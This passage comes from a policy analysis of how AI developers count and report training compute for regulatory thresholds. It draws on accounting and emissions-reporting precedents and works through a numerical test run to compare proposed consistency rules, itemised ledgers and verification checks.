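The distinction between policies and estimates fits some compute choices well. Whether to count repeated operations is like a policy, and the expected utilisation is an estimate. But switching from a hardware-based count to an architecture-based one looks like a new technique for measuring the same quantity. Under rules modelled on IAS 8, a developer could probably make that switch without restating its earlier figures, even though the two counts often differ.

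A developer could also argue that its new model is too different for the old policy to apply. Under IAS 8, using a new policy for transactions that differ in substance from earlier ones doesn't count as a change of policy. A move from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model might be such a difference.

Two other provisions of IAS 8 would be useful for compute reporting. A company's accounts don't comply with the standards if it deliberately makes even small errors to achieve a particular presentation. A similar rule would stop a developer from using the 30% margin to deliberately underreport compute. A company also can't excuse an inappropriate accounting policy by disclosing it. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't justify a bad estimation method just by documenting it.

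In accounting, if a company records less of the machine's €10 million cost now, it has to record more later. Compute reporting has no such correction, because operations that a developer leaves out of a training count don't have to appear in any later figure.

### One inventory method for tax and for shareholders

A shop that buys identical items at different prices has to decide which one it sold. Suppose it buys one for $10 and later another for $14, then sells one for $20. Under the last-in, first-out method (LIFO), it assumes it sold the newer item and made a profit of $6. Under first-in, first-out (FIFO), it assumes it sold the older one and made a profit of $10. When prices are rising, LIFO reduces taxable profit.

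US tax law allows LIFO on one main condition. A company has to show that it used no other inventory method to calculate its profit in reports to owners or lenders (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). The shop can't report a profit of $6 to the tax authority and $10 to its shareholders. Companies usually want to show owners and lenders a high profit, so having to show them the low tax figure is a drawback.

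A company that chooses LIFO must also keep using it unless the tax authority allows or requires a change, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*, a summary of the law.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has applied the condition strictly. In a ruling published by Tax Notes (1975), it considered a company that had used FIFO in its 1973 report to shareholders and wanted to use LIFO for tax. The IRS ruled that the company couldn't meet the condition by recalling the report or issuing a new one based on LIFO.

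Corporate groups once had a way around the rule. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Insilco Corp. v. Commissioner* (1979), three subsidiaries used LIFO in their annual reports to their parent company, but the parent used a different method in its reports to shareholders. The law now treats financially related companies as one taxpayer under the rule, and IRS guidance includes foreign companies in the group.

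A company can still publish figures based on another method if it presents them as supplementary information. The Journal of Accountancy describes a company that failed to label such figures properly. The rule requires the same general method for tax and for published accounts, but the IRS allows a company to use a different variant of LIFO for each. These rulings and guidance don't measure how much the rule changes the profits that companies report.

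This remedy works when a firm reports the same quantity to two audiences and wants one of them to see a high number. AI developers often make only one report, because most of the largest ones keep their training compute secret. A low number may also suit both audiences if the developer advertises efficient training, although a developer raising money for chips might want to show investors a high number.

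Unlike the LIFO rule, a compute rule would have to require the same calculation as well as the same method, because variants of one method can give different counts, as DeepSeek's two utilisation figures did.

### Two figures for electricity emissions

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions usually follow standards from the GHG Protocol. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the guidance on purchased energy, called Scope 2, has required two figures since 2015. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions from the electricity that the company has contracted to buy, and is required where information about such contracts exists.

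Renewable energy certificates account for much of the difference. Each certificate lets a company report zero emissions for one megawatt-hour of electricity, as if a renewable plant had supplied it directly (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2025).

Suppose a company uses 100,000 megawatt-hours from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 80,000 megawatt-hours and applies the grid average to the rest, its market-based figure is 8,000 tonnes, even though its machines still use the same electricity from the same grid.

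#### What happened to the numbers

Many companies didn't publish both figures. Robeco's *Market versus location based scope 2 emissions* (2021) examined data from CDP, which collects companies' environmental reports. Of 2,708 companies that gave a location-based figure, only 56% also gave a market-based one, and large companies did so more often than small ones. Some of the companies that gave only a location-based figure may have operated where a market-based one wasn't required.

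Researchers at Concordia University and the University of Edinburgh studied 115 companies with certified climate targets from 2015 to 2019, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The companies reported that their emissions from purchased energy had fallen by 31%. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* reports that two-thirds of that drop came from certificates that were unlikely to have reduced emissions, and that the researchers estimated the real reduction at about 10%.

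In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) later recalculated the market-based figures of 206 companies under stricter rules, which limited the location and age of the power plant and the type of contract. Under these rules, up to half of the companies would have been behind on their targets.

Publishing two figures doesn't determine which one counts towards a target. The University of Edinburgh Business School found that companies have bought many more certificates since 2015, and that these have become important in their reports of progress towards net-zero targets.

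#### The current revision

In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed tighter rules for the market-based figure. Large companies would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, so a certificate for solar power generated at noon couldn't cover electricity used at midnight. The power would also have to come from a plant that could plausibly supply the company.

The consultation received nearly 1,100 responses, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Some critics thought stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Supporters replied that purchases should help pay for new clean power where and when companies use electricity.

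The GHG Protocol may now keep both approaches. GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the board's meeting on 14 July, reports that a supermajority supported developing two separate market-based measures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board has not decided whether to make either compulsory. If it required both, companies would report three figures instead of two. GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard, produced jointly with the standards body ISO, in the last quarter of 2028.

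Reporting two figures could reveal more about compute than about electricity. The two electricity figures measure different things, so a large gap may just mean that the company bought many certificates. Hardware-based and architecture-based counts estimate the same operations, so a large gap usually means that one has an error or includes extra work.

The comparison with certificates fits better when a developer can lower its compute count without changing the model, for example by publishing its private synthetic data.

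A compute threshold also needs a rule for choosing between two figures. A climate report can show both 40,000 and 8,000 tonnes and let readers judge, but a developer with one figure above the European threshold and one below it needs to know whether it must notify the Commission.

### Few reports and no auditors

Bank supervisors, financial auditors and tax inspectors have established procedures for checking a firm's figures, but no comparable profession exists for compute. An accountant could confirm that a developer's total matches its invoices, but would need an engineer to judge whether its utilisation figure included idle time or its formula accounted for long texts.

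There are also far fewer reports to compare. Robeco had both emissions figures for 1,516 companies, while Erben and colleagues had both counts for only 23 models. A regulator would struggle to detect a pattern of low estimates statistically, especially if it affected only the few models near a threshold. It would have to check individual runs against the developers' logs instead.

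## Which consistency rules would narrow the range?

Two rules would remove most of the range. One would require developers to replace assumed utilisation with measured utilisation after training. The other would require them to list every activity that used compute and give a reason for each one they left out of the total. Making developers commit to one method before training would achieve much less, because they can forecast the total under both methods and choose the method that gives the lower one.

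### The Joint Research Centre study's three rules

Erben and colleagues proposed these rules for the EU:

1. **Count by default.** Developers count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, and may exclude only activities that don't.
2. **Report both methods.** Developers report a hardware-based and an architecture-based count, and the regulator compares the mean of the two with the threshold.
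3. **Skip small items.** Developers don't have to track activities that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about one of them.

The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission adopted neither dual reporting nor the 20% allowance.

The study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two counts), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum). The harmonic mean is lower unless the counts are equal.

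| Higher count ÷ lower count | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Geometric ÷ harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.18 × the lower count | 1.17 × the lower count | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.41 × the lower count | 1.33 × the lower count | 1.06 |
| 10 | 3.16 × the lower count | 1.82 × the lower count | 1.74 |

The choice of mean hardly matters when the two counts differ by a factor of 1.4, the average in the 23-model comparison, but at a factor of 10 it can determine whether the developer has to notify. If the counts are 4.0 × 10^24 and 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.26 × 10^25, above the European threshold, and the harmonic mean is 7.3 × 10^24, below it. A regulator shouldn't rely on either mean when the counts are that far apart, because at least one count is badly wrong or covers different work.

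Using any mean also gives a developer an incentive to lower one of its counts. Suppose both honest counts are 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer cuts the architecture-based count by a third, to 8.0 × 10^24, the geometric mean falls to 9.8 × 10^24 and the model drops below the threshold. If the rule used the higher count instead, the developer would have to lower both counts to gain anything.

Erben and colleagues write that the geometric mean reduces the average difference between methods from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. But 1.18 is only the factor between the lower count and the mean. If the higher count is accurate, the mean is 15% too low.

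They then rounded this 18% up to a 20% allowance, reasoning that anything smaller is lost in measurement noise. But omitting work always lowers the count, whereas noise can also raise it. A developer that omits 20% of its compute reports 80% of the true amount, so the true amount is 25% higher than reported. If the developer also had the 30% margin that the European Commission (2025) allows, it could acceptably report just under 10^25 when the true amount was 1.6 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance would add far less to the margin.

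The study is also unclear about whether developers may leave small items out of the total or only out of their detailed records. The rule covers tracking, but the explanation describes items below 20% as reasonable to exclude.

Casper and colleagues also count nearly everything by default. Their seven principles are meant to produce accounting standards that are practical and hard to game, and that don't discourage developers from managing risks. A developer would itemise its compute in a report that an auditor can check and justify every exemption it claimed. Casper and colleagues take no position on particular laws or thresholds, so each regulator would still have to decide how detailed the report should be.

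### A test run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The model learns partly from 5 trillion tokens of private text, which the developer generated with another model of 100 billion parameters.

- Short formula: 6 × 6 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Attention, at 8% of that: 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Generating the private text: 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP
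- Total: 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The total is above the European threshold, but the short formula's figure is below it.

We need more facts to test the rules. The dataset has 22 trillion tokens, and the model processes 1 trillion of them four times, so it processes 25 trillion in total. Training takes 7 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, so the chips could have performed 2.52 × 10^25 operations at full speed. According to the logs, they performed 40% of that, or 1.01 × 10^25. This is 4% more than the formula with attention gives, because the chips repeated some steps after breakdowns.

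Without any rules, the lowest figure is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which comes from using the dataset's size in the short formula and leaving out the private text. The highest is 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP, which comes from assuming 50% utilisation and adding the private text. The Commission's guidelines already exclude the lowest figure, but California and New York have no such guidelines. The table also allows an assumed utilisation as low as 35%, the bottom of the range that Nvidia's engineers consider healthy.

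### What each rule removes

Each row adds one rule to those above it. The last column shows what the rule would achieve alone.

| Rule added | Lowest (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) | Share of the original range removed | Highest ÷ lowest with this rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 | – | 1.7 |
| One method, fixed before training | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 | 0% | 1.7 |
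| Tokens means tokens processed | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.36 × 10^25 | 16% | 1.5 |
| Measured utilisation | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.11 × 10^25 | 48% | 1.4 |
| Itemised ledger | 1.07 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^25 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Both methods, and the higher count decides | 1.11 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^25 | 6% | 1.5 |

Requiring measured utilisation narrows the range most, but it doesn't settle whether the developer has to notify. With the first three rules in place, the developer can still report 9.0 × 10^24. The whole range moves above the threshold only when the developer also has to account for attention and the private text.

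#### One method, fixed before training

This rule stops a developer from calculating both figures after training and keeping the lower one, but the developer can still forecast both before training and commit to the method with the lower forecast. With an expected utilisation of 40%, the forecasts for this run are 9.0 × 10^24 from the short formula and 1.01 × 10^25 from the chips, so the developer would choose the formula.

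The rule is more useful when the results differ from the forecasts. Suppose the developer expected 35% utilisation and committed to the hardware-based count because that method gave 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If measured utilisation is 40%, the count rises above the threshold, and the developer can't switch to the formula to stay below it.

A consistency rule needs an exception for mistakes. The AI Act's presumption depends on the compute the developer actually used, so a developer that learns its chosen method was wrong can't keep relying on the result.

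#### Tokens processed and measured utilisation

One sentence in the guidelines could define D as the number of tokens processed, which would rule out interpreting it as the dataset's size. The same sentence should address padding, which developers can reasonably leave out of the count.

A rule on utilisation could let developers use an expected value before training and require them to replace it with the measured one afterwards. In the test run, replacing an assumed 35% with the measured value would raise the developer's count from 8.8 × 10^24 to 1.01 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission even before adding the private text. The rule must require the utilisation and the chip-hours to cover the same period.

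#### The higher count decides

A developer needs to use the higher count only when the two estimation methods give counts on opposite sides of a threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, both counts fall on the same side, so the developer could report either.

The hardware-based count is usually higher, but it may include work that developers can legally exclude. If the short formula gives 8.0 × 10^24 and the chips repeated every forward pass to save memory, the hardware-based count is about 1.07 × 10^25. Using that figure would impose duties on the developer of a model that doesn't meet the threshold.

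The developer should therefore be allowed to subtract any excluded compute it can document before comparing the counts. In the test run, subtracting the steps that the chips repeated after breakdowns lowers the hardware-based count to 1.07 × 10^25, which matches the detailed formula's result.

#### The existing proposals on the same run

A developer that followed all three of Erben and colleagues' rules could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the geometric mean of 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25. It could leave out the private text because the rules exclude reusable synthetic data, and ignore attention because it is less than 20% of the total. The result is consistent but 11% below the amount that the Commission's definition requires. The gap would matter less at the 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended, since the run would be far below it.

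Under Casper and colleagues' approach, the developer would start with all 1.11 × 10^25 operations the chips performed and subtract only the exemptions it could justify.

Consistency rules don't resolve disagreements about what counts as training compute, which can have a larger effect on the total. Keep the Future Human, an essay proposing limits on AI, would include in a distilled model's total the training of any larger model that supplied synthetic data. If the larger model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would add 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and raise the test run's total to 1.97 × 10^25 FLOP.

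### An itemised ledger

A ledger for the test run could look like this:

| Entry | How the developer calculated it | Compute (FLOP) | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, without attention | Active parameters and tokens processed | 9.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Attention | Text lengths and model width | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Generating private text | Generator's parameters and all tokens generated | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
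| Steps lost to breakdowns | Chip logs | 3.6 × 10^23 | No, they added nothing to the model |
| **Total counted** | | **1.07 × 10^25** | |
| **Total performed** | | **1.11 × 10^25** | |

Listing an item doesn't force the developer to count it. But if the developer left out the private text, it would still have to list the 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and give a reason for excluding it, and the Commission's guidelines don't provide one. A Californian regulator could use the same ledger to calculate a total under whichever reading of the law it preferred.

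*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a more detailed ledger, designed to show how AI companies divide their chips between research and other uses. The company logs the chip-hours, chip type and time period of every job. For research jobs, it adds the owner, the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs that the job started. When the company runs a finished model, it logs the model and the number of tokens. It records spare chips and downtime as idle, and an outside auditor checks the result.

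Counting idle time separately would make it easier to match the hours with the right utilisation. A regulator would have to adapt the ledger in three ways to use it for training compute.

- **Operations:** The ledger is in chip-hours, which need a different utilisation for each type of job. If the generator in the test run reached only 10% utilisation, it would account for 28% of the chip-hours but 9% of the operations.
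- **Models:** The ledger covers a whole company, so each entry would have to name the model that the work contributed to.
- **Private text:** The ledger records whether the text a model generates feeds into training, but not whether that text is publicly accessible. Developers would need to add this, because the Commission counts only the generation of private synthetic data.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating. They argue that additional measures could make a company's figures accurate to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. The 6% figure is an estimate rather than a test result, and it applies to shares of chip-hours.

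If developers could estimate operations as accurately, the test run's true total would be between 1.01 × 10^25 and 1.14 × 10^25, entirely above the threshold. With a 30% error, it could be between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.39 × 10^25. The Commission could keep the 30% margin for forecasts and reduce it to, say, 10% once training is complete. A report just under 10^25 would then be acceptable only if the true total were no more than 1.1 × 10^25, instead of 1.3 × 10^25.

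### Implied utilisation as a check

Implied utilisation is the architecture-based count divided by the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed. A regulator could ask for an explanation whenever this ratio fell outside a normal range, such as the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give for language models.

| Run | Implied utilisation | Within 20–60%? |
|---|---|---|
| Test run, formula with attention | 39% | Yes |
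| Test run, short formula | 36% | Yes |
| Test run, using the dataset's size | 31% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit peak | 33% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 17% | No |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | No |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | No |

This band is too wide to detect the low figures for the test run. Implied utilisation would fall below 20% only if the developer reported less than 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, under half the true amount. The check would also flag Meta's two small models, whose numbers Meta published voluntarily. It would flag DeepSeek-V3 too if the regulator used the 8-bit peak, so a rule of this kind has to specify which peak speed to use.

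A better rule compares the implied utilisation with the utilisation the developer measured in the same run. Suppose the regulator asks for an explanation when the implied value is more than 10% below the measured one. In the test run, the measured value is 40%, so any implied value below 36% needs explaining. The dataset-based count clearly fails at 31%. The formula with attention passes, but the short formula narrowly fails because its exact value is 35.7%.

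For this comparison, the developer must measure utilisation with the chips' own counters, since a value calculated from the model's design isn't an independent check.

### Restatement and a single set of records

Two more rules, which resemble ones in accounting and tax, make a convenient change of method easier to notice, though they don't directly exclude any figure for the test run.

Suppose the developer had previously trained a model of the same size on half as many tokens and reported 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP from its chip logs. For the new model, it switches to the short formula and reports 9.0 × 10^24. If it has to restate the earlier figure with the new method, that figure falls to 4.5 × 10^24, which shows the regulator that the new method gives about 11% less for the same kind of model. Correcting the new figure by the same proportion gives 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

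Restatement has no effect on a developer's first model. It also requires the regulator to have the figure for the earlier model, which it may not have if that model was below the threshold.

Another rule would require the developer to report the same figure to regulators, to investors and in research papers. If the developer published the test run's parameter count and its 25 trillion training tokens, anyone could calculate 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have difficulty justifying a figure of 7.9 × 10^24 to a regulator. The rule would have little effect on developers that publish neither parameter counts nor token counts.

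A strict version would also be impractical, because the laws use different definitions. The developer might correctly report 1.07 × 10^25 in the EU but 9.7 × 10^24 in a state that didn't count synthetic data. A better rule would require one set of records and an explanation of any difference between totals, in this case a single line for the private text.

### Costs and objections

Most of the rules cost large developers little, but each one also creates new ways to arrive at a low figure.

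| Rule | Cost to an honest developer | New way to lower the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One method, fixed before training | Can't switch if the method fits badly | Forecast both counts and commit to the lower |
| Higher count decides | A second calculation | Leave the same item out of both |
| Measured utilisation | Keeping logs for the whole run | Use a measurement from an unusually slow period |
| Tokens processed | Almost none | Label real tokens as padding |
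| Itemised ledger | Labelling every job | Move work into an exempt category |
| Restatement | Recalculating figures for earlier models | Present a new method as a better estimate |
| One set of records | Explaining differences between definitions | Publish nothing |
| Explanation of unusual utilisation | Explaining honest but unusual runs | Alter the chip-hours to fit |

A developer would be making a false statement if it mislabelled tokens, altered its chip-hours or knowingly used an unrepresentative measurement. The other responses could be lawful.

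#### Allowances and exemptions

Attention and the private text together make up 16% of the test run's compute. A developer with a 20% allowance could leave out both and report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Forum's 5% allowance, it couldn't leave out attention, which is 7% of the total.

An exemption for safety work would need to cover only 7% of this run to bring it below the threshold. The developer could reach that share by describing about three-quarters of the private text as safety training. Even under Casper and colleagues' narrower exemption, an auditor would have to judge whether the text also taught general skills. A regulator that wanted to encourage safety work could waive a fee or simplify a report without changing the compute count.

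#### Trade secrets

Developers may not want to reveal a model's size or the amount of training data, but they can report the compute total alone without revealing either. If the short formula gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a reader can work out that parameters times tokens equals 1.5 × 10^24, but not the number of parameters or tokens.

Reporting both methods requires more disclosure, since the regulator needs the inputs to check the architecture-based count. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based measurement, partly because utilisation is usually less sensitive than a model's design. A regulator could accept the hardware-based count alone for models far from a threshold and ask for the architecture-based inputs, in confidence, only when the count was close to the threshold. With a ledger, the developer can keep the code and datasets on its own systems and let an auditor inspect a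 sample.

#### The burden on small developers

The simplest protection is to multiply chip time by peak speed. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, a run of less than 2.8 million chip-hours can't exceed 10^25 FLOP. If there were no compute from synthetic data generation or earlier training to add, the developer would need only this one calculation and no utilisation logs.

For the 10^23 threshold, the same shortcut covers only runs of up to about 28,000 chip-hours, so more small companies would have to make a full count. But that threshold has a narrower definition, which would let them leave ordinary synthetic data out of the count.

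Larger companies already track their training compute for other duties, as industry lobbyists acknowledged in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to account carefully for its compute spending, but warn that internal estimates may be less formal than a regulator would need. The extra work is mainly labelling jobs and keeping the records.

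#### Other companies' hardware

A developer can't measure utilisation on someone else's chips. If it had bought the 5 trillion tokens of private text from another company, it might have to guess the size of the model that generated them.

For the test run, this wouldn't affect the outcome, because the total falls below the threshold only if the generator has fewer than 28 billion active parameters. A guess of 50 billion gives a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and a guess of 200 billion gives 1.17 × 10^25. When a total is closer to the threshold, the supplier could tell the regulator how many operations its model uses per token without telling the customer. If the supplier refused, the regulator could set a default value high enough that developers had no reason to prefer it.

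#### New techniques

Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design training methods around it, and that new methods may appear in less than a year. Counting all activities by default helps because new ones are included until the regulator excludes them. A ledger also has a line for activities that the rule writers didn't foresee.

Neither approach covers compute that a developer moves out of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds attach duties to training compute but not to inference, the use of a finished model. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer when it answers questions. This reduces the training compute actually used, so even a perfectly consistent count would give a lower figure.

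#### False records

All of these checks compare numbers supplied by the developer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no compute regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported training compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. If a developer understated its tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion, the two counts would agree and the implied utilisation would look normal.

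Energy records would make it harder to underreport chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating chip-hours from the energy used in training and comparing the result with the developer's report. If each chip in the test run used one kilowatt, including cooling, the 7 million chip-hours would take 7 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported only 5 million chip-hours would have to explain why it used 40% more electricity than expected. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, although this would also cast suspicion on honest developers that train efficiently.

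### Standards work in 2026

None of the standards projects below would settle how to count the operations in a training run.

According to the news service MLex, the Commission is delaying technical standards for general-purpose models while it tests its voluntary code of practice.

In June, ISO (2026) published a specification on training efficiency that helps developers compare and improve training strategies. IEEE's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee is drafting a recommended practice on distributed training with performance indicators that could eventually help developers measure utilisation in the same way. A 2026 ITU document defines "AI compute" as hardware and software infrastructure rather than a number of operations.

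The most relevant project may be IEEE's *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement*, which began in September 2025. It will define which activities belong to a model's training and what data developers need to assess them. A developer that had to list those activities for emissions could use the same list in a compute ledger.

China has gone further in standardising how computing capacity is reported. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes how operators convert the capacity of all their chips to a theoretical 32-bit peak speed and report it every quarter. Inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. According to the paper, the method is stable and resistant to manipulation but coarse. The method measures a region's total computing power, not how much a developer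 used for one model, but inspecting meters would also help to verify chip-hours.

Without waiting for a standard, the Commission could use its power under Article 53(5) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, to require developers to include measured utilisation, tokens processed and an itemised ledger in their technical documentation. The documentation duty also applies to most general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Office could request comparable records for a model that its developer had placed just under that threshold.
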